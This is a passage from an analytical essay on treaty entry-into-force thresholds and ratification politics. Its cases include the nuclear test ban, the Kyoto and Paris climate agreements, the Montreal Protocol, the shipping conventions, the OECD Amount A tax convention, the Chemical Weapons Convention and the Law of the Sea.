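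| A list, with provisional application if ratifying states agreed | Austria | Only provisionally |

Australia proposed a waiver taken from the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Many delegations thought it would not suit a test ban, whose verification depended on a shared monitoring network and inspections. Mexico called the American version of the waiver "multi-hostage taking", because any of the five nuclear powers could still have blocked the conference. The United States opposed Austria's proposal, arguing that states applying the treaty provisionally could not legally force an inspection on a suspect.

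The table assumes that the same states would have ratified under every rule, which is open to the doubts raised earlier. Even so, a more flexible rule would not have helped much if it still depended on the five nuclear powers, three of which have no ratification in place today. A rule that only counted ratifications would have brought the treaty into force, but Britain and France would be the only nuclear-armed states bound by it. Weston would presumably have seen that as the failure he had predicted. Johnson expects that a treaty in force would have put more pressure on the others to join.

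### Where the treaty stands

The treaty's own preparatory organisation confirms the current figures. CTBTO (2026) gives 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of July 2026, when Tonga joined. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a Russian newspaper's guide to the treaty from mid-November, has the same totals. Of the 179 ratifications, only 35 come from the 44 states whose ratification the treaty requires. The other nine fall into three groups:

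| Position | States |
| --- | --- |
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 | Russia |

The listed states ratified quickly at first. The *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), prepared for the September 2025 conference, gives each state's ratification date. Half of the 44 had ratified by 24 September 1999, exactly three years after the treaty opened for signature. The total reached 31 in February 2001, but the next five ratifications took eleven years, ending with Indonesia's in February 2012. The total has since fallen from 36 to 35.

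The early pace of ratification was a poor guide to the later pace. Most of the states that ratified early had no nuclear weapons and no rival about to test one, so their ratifications gave little information about what India or China would do.

### Who is waiting for whom

President Clinton was the first to sign the treaty, and the US Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999. Only 48 senators voted in favour, 19 short of a full two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that other states could cheat without detection and that the United States could not maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but his administration put a new arms treaty with Russia first, and the Senate never voted on the test ban again. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), the first Trump administration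 said it would not seek ratification. President Biden formally changed this policy, with no practical result.

China appears to be waiting for the United States. In 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group, predicted that China would very likely ratify the treaty once the United States had. During the negotiations, China's ambassador said China would stop testing once the treaty was in force. Some delegates took this to mean that it would keep testing until then, but it stopped in 1996.

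India has cited both disarmament and other countries' inaction as reasons for staying out. According to the Center, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh suggested in 2009 that American ratification would probably get India's own process moving. On the day the General Assembly adopted the treaty, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, supported the text but said that Pakistan would not sign until the regional situation allowed it. Diplomats understood this to mean that Pakistan would wait for India to sign. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

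On these accounts, the United States would have to move first, followed by China, India and then Pakistan. This order is plausible, but only the last step, Pakistan following India, is based on anything close to a stated condition. American ratification in 1999 might have started the sequence, or it might have shown that China or India had other reasons for staying out.

In the Middle East, each government cites the conduct of others in the region. Bjertén reports that at the 2025 conference Israel tied its ratification to the regional situation and said that verification in the region had to work first. It complained that some neighbours' monitoring stations were unfinished or supplied no data, and accused Iran of obstructing the preparatory organisation. Iran replied that Israel's nuclear weapons were the greatest obstacle to a nuclear-free Middle East. Egypt said that states could not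 call for the test ban to enter into force without also addressing universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel has never joined. It added that treating all the missing states alike was "not only illogical but counterproductive". Iran has also complained, much as India has, that the test ban falls short of its original disarmament aims.

Russia is unusual because it ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and then withdrew its ratification in 2023. President Putin described the withdrawal as a way to correct the imbalance created by the United States' failure to ratify, and said that Russia would not test unless the United States did. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice to withdraw and explain what extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The long delay in entry into force made it easier for Russia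 to withdraw and left even completed ratifications insecure.

North Korea fits none of these chains. When the negotiators drew up the list, it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had promised not to make nuclear weapons. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and carried out its first nuclear test in 2006. The negotiators had therefore given a veto to a state they did not yet see as one of the main obstacles.

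In theory, none of these governments needs to wait, because Article XIV already guarantees that China cannot be bound before the United States, or Pakistan before India. If states mainly wanted assurance that their rivals would be bound too, the clause should have led them to ratify soon after adoption. Britain expected Pakistan to reason this way, but Pakistan did not sign.

A government may not want to give up a bargaining chip, or to defend the treaty at home when it will not enter into force soon. Signing or ratifying also creates an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which a test would presumably violate. A government may want to keep the option of testing and use its rival's refusal as a respectable excuse. Outsiders cannot tell from public statements whether a government's condition is real or an excuse. Only ratification by the rival would show which it is, and that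 has not yet happened in any of these pairs.

### What works without entry into force

The signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set up a preparatory commission, commonly known as the CTBTO, in November 1996, and its staff began work in Vienna the following March. The commission promotes ratification and prepares the verification system to be ready when the treaty takes effect. It was intended to last only until then, but in practice it has become a permanent institution. It reports nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

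The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network uses seismic stations, underwater microphones and sensors for very low-frequency sound to detect nuclear explosions. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases from the air. The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations and 14 laboratories, 91 per cent of the total, had been certified by the end of 2025. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and signatories receive its first analysis of a suspected explosion within hours.

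States that have not ratified also take part in the monitoring. In 2025 the commission certified a new station in China and recertified one in the United States. Funding is less secure, because the commission's members gave it no increase for inflation in its 2026 and 2027 budget, even though old equipment needs replacing. In August 2026 The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that money problems were threatening the monitoring work.

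Governments have also largely stopped testing. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before the treaty opened for signature. The CTBTO counts ten occasions of testing since then, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested this century. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, observed that no state had exploded a nuclear device after signing the treaty.

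The treaty did not cause all of this. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations began. The treaty's influence is easier to see in France and China, which both carried out their final tests during the talks and stopped in time to sign. But both governments may have signed because they had collected the data they needed.

This restraint rests mainly on national moratoria, which are voluntary and which a government can end at any time. On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with the country's rivals. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for the weapons, and that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of the missiles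 that carry warheads. Days later, Trump told CBS that other countries were testing and the United States was not. Admiral Richard Correll of US Strategic Command then said that neither China nor Russia was conducting nuclear tests.

A year later, the United States had still not said whether it would resume explosive testing. Comănescu (2026) reports in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* that Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy in Vienna, said in November 2026 that Russia would answer any American test with proportionate measures. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen that month, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. They announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

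Russia's withdrawal did not remove its signature, and the Arms Control Association argues that Russia must therefore still avoid acts against the treaty's purpose. The American position is less certain, because lawyers could disagree about whether an administration's statement that it will not seek ratification is clear enough to end that duty.

On-site inspection is the main thing missing. Once the treaty is in force, a party can ask for inspectors to visit the place where it suspects an explosion, but until then no state has to admit them. For now, the commission can only train for inspections, and it planned a large exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014.

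Inspections would matter most for small explosions that a state tried to hide. A state can weaken the seismic waves by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives to learn how to recognise such a blast. China allegedly conducts decoupled nuclear tests in secret. Monitoring stations might pick up a faint and ambiguous signal from one. Inspectors could look for physical evidence, but without the treaty in force, an accusation can remain unresolved for years.

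### Two treaties that waited much less

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. It took effect 66 days after they signed it. The US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, voted 80 to 19 in favor, but it later rejected the comprehensive test ban.

These three states had written the treaty themselves, and each had accepted the terms before it opened for signature. The treaty then entered into force quickly, but the states had agreed on a text only years after India's prime minister called for a halt to testing in 1954. The terms were also easier to accept because the treaty banned nuclear explosions only in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, so all three states could continue developing weapons by testing underground.

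The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the same three states, which served as its depositaries, and any forty others. That made 43 ratifications, one fewer than the comprehensive test ban requires, but the treaty entered into force in 1970, only twenty months after it opened for signature in 1968. The two treaties' different histories suggest that the number of ratifications is not the main obstacle.

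Forty of the 43 required ratifications could come from any state, so most holdouts could be replaced. China and France, which the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Johnson thinks the treaty would probably never have taken effect if it had required ratification by every state with nuclear capabilities in 1968.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's formula would not have brought the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force, because the United States, one of the three states the formula named, has never ratified the test ban. The formula worked in 1970 because those three states had led the effort to conclude the treaty and had little to give up. The treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons and barred the other parties from acquiring any. The test ban needs ratification by the states whose weapons programmes it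 restricts most.

Of the 44 listed states, the negotiators most wanted to bind eight, and only two of those, Britain and France, have ratifications in place. All of the other 36 do except Egypt, Iran and North Korea. A list of only those eight would therefore have removed three of the nine holdouts, but the remaining six would still have blocked the treaty. The longer list did add to the risk, because every listed state had to ratify, and North Korea shows that an apparently minor state can become a serious obstacle. But prior agreement among the states that mattered most explains more of the difference.

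Three treaties are too few to separate the effect of the named states' agreement from the effect of their reasons for agreeing. The named states may have consented to the earlier treaties only because those treaties required so little of them. The negotiators of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty also chose carefully which states to name. They knew that China and France were pursuing nuclear weapons, but they did not require either to ratify. Both continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, and neither has joined the treaty. If the treaty had required either one to ratify, it would still not be in force.

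## Treaties that needed a share of emissions, shipping or profits

A treaty can depend on one country without naming it. If the parties must account for 55 per cent of some total, states that together hold more than 45 per cent can keep the treaty from entering into force by staying out, and one state with that much can do so alone. The table applies this arithmetic to five treaties, the last of which is a draft convention on taxing multinational companies.

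| Treaty | Share required | Holdouts can block with | Largest single share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | More than 45% | United States, about 36% |
| Paris Agreement | 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | More than 45% | China, about 20% |
| Ballast Water | 35% of shipping tonnage | More than 65% | Panama, under 25% |
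| Hong Kong (ship recycling) | 40% of shipping tonnage | More than 60% | Panama or Liberia, under 25% |
| Amount A (company tax) | 600 of 999 points | 400 points | United States, 486 |

Only the tax convention gives one state a veto from the outset. But every state that refuses to join reduces the total share the others can reach, so a state with a much smaller share can later decide whether a treaty takes effect, as Russia did with the Kyoto Protocol.

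### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The United States signed the protocol in 1998, but President Bush rejected it in March 2001. The remaining industrialised countries had produced about 64 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions, which was still enough to bring the protocol into force. But without Russia, which had produced about 17 per cent, the rest could reach only 47 per cent.

Japan was briefly in a similar position. It held about 8.5 per cent, and Australia, which stayed out until 2007, held about 2 per cent. Without these two and the United States, the others would have had about 53 per cent. Japan ratified on 4 June 2002, a few days after the European Union and its fifteen members, leaving Russia as the only pivotal state still outside.

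Reaching the required number of ratifications was much easier. According to the United Nations register, Iceland's ratification on 23 May 2002 was the fifty-fifth. Only three of the first 55 countries to ratify (the Czech Republic, Iceland and Romania) were industrialised countries whose emissions counted towards the share. More than 120 parties had ratified by the time Russia did so on 18 November 2004, and the protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005.

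Russia had little to lose by joining, so the cost of cutting emissions does not explain why it waited. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, and the economic collapse of the 1990s had already cut them by about a third. It could also expect to sell its unused allowance to other parties, although the American refusal had removed the largest likely buyer.

Russia demanded more credit for the carbon its forests absorb, and at Marrakesh in November 2001 the other governments raised the limit on that credit from about 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia also wanted European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. It agreed on terms for its entry with the European Union on 21 May 2004, and President Putin said the same day that the Union's flexibility would help and that Russia would move faster towards ratifying the Kyoto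 Protocol. The Russian parliament approved ratification that October.

Russia acted much like a state holding out for concessions. It made specific demands and ratified six months after the last one was met. But the two sides never formally linked trade to climate, and Russian officials disagreed about whether emission limits would hold back economic growth. The forest concession alone had not been enough, since Russia waited another three years after getting it.

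Russia also had bargaining power partly because the drafters had fixed each country's share of emissions at 1990 levels. It still counted for 17 per cent in 2004, although its emissions had fallen far since 1990.

The encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol* puts the parties' share of emissions at 61.6 per cent in December 2007. Without Russia, the share would have been below 45 per cent, so three more years of ratifications by other states would not have brought the protocol into force.

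More than sixty states joined the Kyoto Protocol after Russia had made its entry into force certain. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Algeria, Nigeria and Venezuela joined within four months. These oil exporters had no emission cuts to make under the protocol, and as parties they could vote on how it would work, so their joining is weaker evidence than usual against free riding as the reason for delay.

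### Why the Paris Agreement took less than a year

The Paris Agreement uses the same two numbers as the Kyoto Protocol, but its percentage covers global greenhouse gas emissions (Article 21, reproduced in Lewik's *Total global greenhouse gas emissions*), whereas Kyoto's covered only carbon dioxide from industrialised countries. This reduced the United States' share from 36 per cent to about 18 per cent. China, whose emissions had not counted towards Kyoto's percentage, now had about 20 per cent.

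One country's refusal to join could not have made the Paris threshold as hard to meet as Kyoto's became. Without the United States, the remaining countries would still have accounted for 82 per cent of emissions. Without China as well, they would have accounted for 62 per cent, but the agreement could not then have entered into force without the European Union.

Fifteen states, most of them small islands, ratified on 22 April 2016, the day the agreement opened for signature. By the end of August there were 24 parties, with about 1 per cent of global emissions. Then the pace changed:

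| Date in 2016 | Who ratified | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September | China and the United States, together | Adds about 38 per cent |
| 21 September | 31 states, including Brazil and Mexico | Passes 55 parties |
| 2 October | India | Adds about 4 per cent |
| 5 October | European Union, Canada and others | Passes 55 per cent |
| 4 November | | Entry into force |

The order in which states joined suggests that the two largest emitters prompted others to follow. By joining together, the two also removed a common reason for delay, because neither risked being bound while the other stayed out. The states holding up the test ban treaty, by contrast, are still waiting for one another to ratify first.

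A rival explanation is that the Paris Agreement required less of states. The Kyoto text, as printed by the Parliament of Australia, required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels in the period 2008 to 2012, and set a numerical limit for each country. The Paris Agreement requires each state to submit a plan, but the state chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. These lighter obligations allowed President Obama to join without a Senate vote.

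The Paris Agreement's light obligations probably explain why governments could ratify it quickly, but those obligations had been just as light in May 2016. Many governments ratified in September and October partly because of the American election on 8 November. Donald Trump had promised to pull the United States out, and a party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force, then must wait another year to leave. Governments therefore had a reason to bring the agreement into force before he could take office. It entered into force in November 2016, so the United States could not formally withdraw until November 2020.

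Governments would have ratified at about the same time whether they were rushing to meet this deadline or copying China and the United States. The joint ratification still made the deadline feasible, because without those 38 percentage points almost everyone else would have had to ratify. It seems more reasonable to credit the joint ratification with the timing than with other governments' willingness to join.

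Russia held up the Kyoto Protocol for more than two years after Japan ratified it. The Paris Agreement entered into force without Russia, which did not ratify it until October 2019, almost three years later, and nobody had to offer Russia anything in the meantime.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement stayed in force after both withdrawals.

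### How trade limits rewarded joining the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds requirement, states consuming just over a third of the controlled chemicals could have blocked the treaty. The largest consumers were the United States and the European Community. *Article 16*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, set the protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989 if states had met the conditions by then, and otherwise ninety days after they did.

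The United States ratified in April 1988. The European Community and several of its members did so on 16 December, sixteen days before the target date. The first obligation was also fairly mild. FCDO (1990), the British government's printing of the text, shows that each party initially had only to keep its yearly consumption of the main group of chemicals at or below the 1986 level, starting in the seventh month after entry into force. Deeper cuts followed.

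The protocol separately restricted trade with states that stayed out. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of entry into force. They then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties as well. They also had to consider a ban on goods made with the chemicals, even if the finished goods contained none. Non-parties that could show they were complying anyway could be exempt.

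The protocol discouraged exports to non-parties through the way it measures consumption. Each party's consumption is its production plus its imports, minus its exports, but from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 tonnes of a chemical, imported none and sold 20 tonnes to a non-party, its consumption would be 80 tonnes under the original calculation but 100 under the later one. To stay within its limit, it would have to use less at home or export to a party instead.

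A country outside the protocol therefore faced losing both suppliers and customers. The size of that loss depended on who had already joined. A refrigerator exporter could have ignored a protocol with ten small parties, but because the parties accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, staying out could close its most valuable markets. The threshold thus helped to make the trade limits effective from the start. Each further ratification then made staying out a little worse, which is the condition for a tipping game like the one in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

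Barrett credits this threat with deterring free riding, and it is the best available explanation for why production did not move abroad. But states also had other reasons to join. China and India stayed out until after 1990, when the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs. Companies were also finding substitutes for the chemicals more cheaply than many had expected. Every UN member eventually joined the protocol, but the record of who joined does not show how much of this was due to the trade limits, the fund or the substitutes.

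### Flag states and the shipping conventions

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, its flag state, which is responsible for applying international rules on board. Panama and Liberia let foreign owners register ships, and their two registers hold a large part of the world's fleet. A treaty that weights states by registered tonnage therefore gives them more influence than the size of their economies would suggest.

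The Ballast Water Convention of 2004 requires ships to treat the water they carry for stability, because it can spread invasive species from one sea to another. To enter into force, it needed 30 states with 35 per cent of world tonnage. Finland's ratification on 8 September 2016 raised the total to 35.1441 per cent, according to a notice from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping (IMO, 2016). The convention had 52 parties by then, so the number of states had long since stopped being the obstacle.

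Chambers, in *Finnish ballast water convention approval to trigger global ratification*, put Finland's fleet at only 0.14 per cent of the world total. A state can be pivotal under a weighted threshold simply because it ratifies last, but Finland could not have demanded much for its ratification, because any other country with a slightly larger fleet could have taken its place.

Panama was in a stronger position, though it did not have a veto. It had the world's largest shipping register, and when it joined in October 2016, a month after Finland, it raised the total to about 53 per cent. If Panama had ratified earlier, the convention could have taken effect years sooner with fewer parties. Without it, the required 35 per cent had to come from many smaller fleets.

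Flag states that delayed joining may have been keeping their options open until practical questions were settled, rather than free riding. A party to the convention must hold visiting ships to its rules even if their flag state has not joined, so Panamanian ships could not have escaped the requirements for long. The delay also arose because most ships would need new treatment equipment. The IMO describes long work on guidelines to answer concerns about whether approved systems would be available and how governments should test them. By 2016 owners could choose from more than sixty approved systems.

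The 2009 Hong Kong Convention on the safe recycling of ships had a more complicated threshold. It required 15 states that together had 40 per cent of world tonnage and enough capacity to recycle at least 3 per cent of their combined fleets each year. This formula effectively required both the leading flag states and the top ship-recycling nations to join, according to The Maritime Executive's *Liberia, Bangladesh Provide Final Signatures to Bring HKC into Force* (2023).

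Liberia and Bangladesh ratified the Hong Kong Convention on 26 June 2023, and it took effect two years later. According to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023), Liberia's ratification met the tonnage condition. The 22 parties then held 45.81 per cent of world merchant tonnage, 5.81 points above the required 40 per cent. Panama had already joined, and its share and Liberia's were each well above that margin, so the total would have fallen below 40 per cent if either had been missing.

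The treaty needed both flag states and states with recycling yards, two groups with different interests, and the recycling condition could become harder to meet as more flag states joined. The IMO's figures imply a combined fleet of about 720 million gross tons, a measure of ships' internal volume, so the parties needed to be able to recycle about 21.6 million gross tons a year. They had capacity for 23.8 million. If Liberia had joined without Bangladesh, its ships would have raised the required capacity without adding many recycling yards.

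Norwegian funding helped bring Bangladesh into the treaty. Norway had spent about US$4 million since 2015 on an IMO-run project to train workers, improve yards and prepare the laws that Bangladesh needed. The IMO says the project played a significant part in the decision to join. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a government that cannot yet make its yards comply has good reason not to ratify. The money probably did more to help Bangladesh comply than to persuade it to join.

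### Amount A and the American veto

A convention on where the largest multinational companies pay tax has the most explicit weighted threshold in recent negotiations, and it has never taken effect. Around 140 countries and territories negotiated it through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Countries with many customers but few company headquarters wanted a larger share of the tax. The proposed new taxing right is called Amount A.

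It would apply to companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10 per cent, as the Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement* explains. The countries where a company's customers are could tax a quarter of the profit above that margin. A company with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit would have €20 billion above the margin, and those countries could tax €5 billion of it.

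To enter into force, the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* requires 30 ratifications from states that together hold at least 600 points under Article 48. The points reflect how many of the affected companies have their ultimate parent in each place. The United States has 486, China 94, Hong Kong 88, France 56 and the United Kingdom 49. Without the United States, all the other holders together have 513 points, 87 short of the threshold.

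The United States would have had a second veto after ratifying. Once states had satisfied the two conditions, they would have to meet to decide whether to bring the convention into force. That decision would need a majority of the ratifying states and, again, 600 points. If they could not agree, they would meet every six months until they did.

A third veto would arise after entry into force, because the convention would end if a withdrawal left the remaining parties with fewer than 550 points. On the published figures, an American withdrawal would end it. Parties could not give notice of withdrawal in the first five years. The conference of the parties, which would not exist until the convention was in force, would later update the points, so this power might change as companies moved or grew.

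A threshold lower than 600 points might have achieved little. The convention was meant to override existing tax treaties that would otherwise stop countries from taxing these profits, but it could not override a treaty with the United States unless the United States joined. According to the Tax Foundation, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that about 70 per cent of the profits to be reallocated came from American companies. The points were based on the number of companies rather than their profits, so they understated how much the scheme depended on American participation.

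The same committee estimated that Amount A would probably have cost the United States $1.4 billion in tax revenue in one year. That is a small sum for the federal government, which suggests that the lost revenue alone would not have ruled out American consent. Ratification would still have needed broad support in Washington for a plan that gave other countries more rights to tax American companies.

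The Inclusive Framework released the text of its multilateral tax convention in October 2023 (OECD, *Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges of globalisation*, 2023). Governments came close to adopting it. According to an OECD report to finance ministers, only one jurisdiction objected in June 2024. On 20 January 2025, however, President Trump ended American participation by memorandum (Digital Policy Alert, *US implementation of OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A*). The consultancy A&M Tax found no progress during 2025 and noted that the planned dates for signature and ratification had passed.

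The convention was delayed before adoption, and states were never able to ratify it, so strictly speaking its threshold did not cause the delay. But governments could work out in advance whether the threshold could be met, and after the United States left, they had little reason to sign a text that they could not bring into force.

Countries have since stopped trying to revive Amount A. In March 2026 a senior US Treasury official told a European audience that the plan containing it was not the framework for resuming talks, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *TAX TAKE* (2026) reports that members chose a new dialogue instead. EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report' ahead of G20 Finance Ministers* (2026) found no timetable for it. In May, Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks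 by Year-End* (2026) reported that the G7 countries had asked for a progress report by the end of the year. On 30 October, Pinner's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* (2026) reported that the participating countries had asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work.

Without the convention, countries can still tax digital companies on their own. The convention listed such taxes in Austria, France, India, Italy, Spain, Tunisia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, all of which were supposed to end once Amount A took effect. These taxes give other governments some leverage over the United States, which opposes them. But the Treasury official repeated in March that Washington was willing to act against countries that impose them, and Canada had already dropped its planned tax in June 2025.

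## Treaties that needed only a number of states

If the tax convention had needed only thirty ratifications from any states, the United States could not have blocked it. When a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications, willing states can bring it into force on their own, and the major states then have to decide how to respond. Governments have tried this kind of threshold in treaties on weapons, oceans, trade, rivers and pandemics, with very different results.

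| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Major states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | United States joined four days before the start, Russia six months after it |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 60 | Most joined after a 1994 agreement changed the terms; United States still outside |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition | 50 | No nuclear-armed state has joined |
| High Seas Treaty | 60 | China joined a month before the start; United States outside |
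| International Trade Organization | 27, later 20 | United States never accepted, and the charter never took effect |
| Watercourses Convention | 35 | China voted against it and has stayed out |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 60 | Not yet open for signature |

### The chemical weapons deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires parties to destroy any they have. It was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. *Article XX* (Pearson and Sims, 1999) reports that only twenty states had ratified it two years after it opened for signature in January 1993. Hungary supplied the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, before either the United States or Russia, which held the largest stockpiles, had ratified. The convention was therefore set to take effect on 29 April 1997.

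President Clinton had sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993, but his administration did little to push it while Democrats controlled the chamber. After Republicans won control in 1994, Jesse Helms, who opposed the convention, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and held it there for months. An attempt to get it through the Senate in September 1996 failed. Hungary's ratification then set a date after which further delay would disadvantage the United States.

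States that stayed out of the convention would also lose trade. From the start, parties could not trade the most dangerous chemicals with them, and after three years the ban would extend to a second list, which included chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. The American chemical industry's trade association estimated that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in sales, and the industry lobbied hard for ratification.

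The United States would also have missed the founding of the organisation that runs the convention. Its member states were to meet in The Hague on 6 May to choose an executive council and a director-general. Pearson and Sims note that the organisation's staff had to come from states that were parties to the convention, so Americans could not have served as inspectors.

The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it entered into force. Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, credits the deadline with moving the issue to the top of the national agenda, but lists it among several causes. The presidential election was over, so Republicans could vote for the treaty without giving Clinton a victory during the campaign. A new foreign policy team had made it a priority, and senior military officers supported it. Parachini had chaired a coalition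 that worked for ratification, so he had good reason to study what worked, but perhaps also to overestimate the campaign's influence. The election and the 65th ratification came within a week of each other, so comparing the failure in September with the success in April cannot separate their effects, though the deadline explains the date of the vote better than the size of the majority.

Helms still had bargaining power. He released the convention after the administration agreed to merge the arms control agency into the State Department, a reorganisation he had long wanted. Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party* describes five further conditions that opponents tried to attach. One would have made the United States wait to ratify until China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and every state that sponsored terrorism had done so. Another would have made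 it wait for Russia. These two conditions would, in effect, have made US ratification depend on named states, although the treaty's own threshold named none. The Senate removed all five by majority vote.

The United States deposited its ratification on 25 April. Twelve more states, including China and South Korea, did so before the convention took effect, bringing the total to 87 by Leklem's count, or 80 according to Pearson and Sims. Also on 25 April, Russia's lower house postponed its decision, citing "very difficult economic conditions", as RFE/RL (1997) reported. It approved the convention on 31 October by 288 votes to 75, and on 5 November Russia became the 104th state to ratify, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Ratifies CWC* (1997). Russia's stockpile of about 40,000 tons was the largest in the world.

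Russia may also have ratified when it did to have a place in the organisation. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Russia said it would take "the most active part" in a conference of the parties that December because the decisions would affect its economic interests. But the United States had also ratified by then, and that may have influenced Russia more than the conference did.

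The pace of ratification is better evidence than either country's vote. Pearson and Sims count ten new ratifications in the six months to January 1997 and thirty in the next six. By then the convention needed no more ratifications to enter into force, which counts against free riding as the reason for the earlier delay. It is harder to tell whether these states were following one another or all reacting to the same date.

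### What differed from the test ban

Two and a half years later, a Senate with a similar Republican majority rejected the nuclear test ban, with the same president in office. Twenty-nine Republicans had voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only four voted for the test ban. It is tempting to put this down to the two thresholds, because the test ban's list meant that no start date could ever press the Senate. But the treaties differed in other ways too:

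| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear test ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start without the United States | Yes, on a fixed date | Impossible |
| Trade limits on states outside | Yes | None |
| What the United States had to give up | Weapons it had committed to destroy in 1985 | The option of testing weapons it meant to keep |
| Who negotiated it | The Reagan and Bush administrations | The Clinton administration |
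| Industry lobby | Strongly in favour | No comparable industry |

The third difference, probably the largest, is that the states with the most to give up had already largely settled the matter between themselves, as they had with the 1963 test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons. By 1997 most officers saw little military use for these weapons, and the convention mainly made other countries do what the United States had already decided to do.

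Parachini compared the two treaties in 1997, two years before the Senate voted on the test ban, and concluded that the balance did "not bode well" for the ban there.

If the test ban treaty had needed ratification by any sixty states, the Senate would have faced a start date, but the United States would have lost little by missing it. American companies would have lost no sales, and countries that sign the treaty already receive the monitoring data without ratifying. The United States would have had no seat on the treaty's executive council and no say in inspections, which might have changed a few senators' votes, but approval required nineteen more.

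### Changing the terms of the Law of the Sea

The Law of the Sea Convention covers nearly every use of the ocean, but the main dispute was over Part XI, which governs mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Part XI set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted a licence had to explore two sites and give one up for use by the Enterprise or developing countries. It could also be required to sell the Enterprise its technology. Industrialised states had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and limits on seabed output protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

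In 1982 President Reagan objected to these terms and to how the Authority would make decisions. The United States had no guaranteed seat on its council, and after some years of mining, three-quarters of the parties could impose new rules on the rest. The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, while Britain and West Germany abstained and then declined to sign.

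The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea needed sixty ratifications to enter into force, and developing countries could supply them without any of the industrialised states that objected to its seabed mining rules. Iceland was the only Western industrialised country among the first sixty to ratify. As the total rose, both sides had reason to worry. The ratifying states would soon be responsible for a Seabed Authority without the members expected to fund it or any of the companies able to mine. The industrialised states risked having others set up the Authority and write its detailed rules, while the navigation terms they liked stayed tied to a mining system they rejected.

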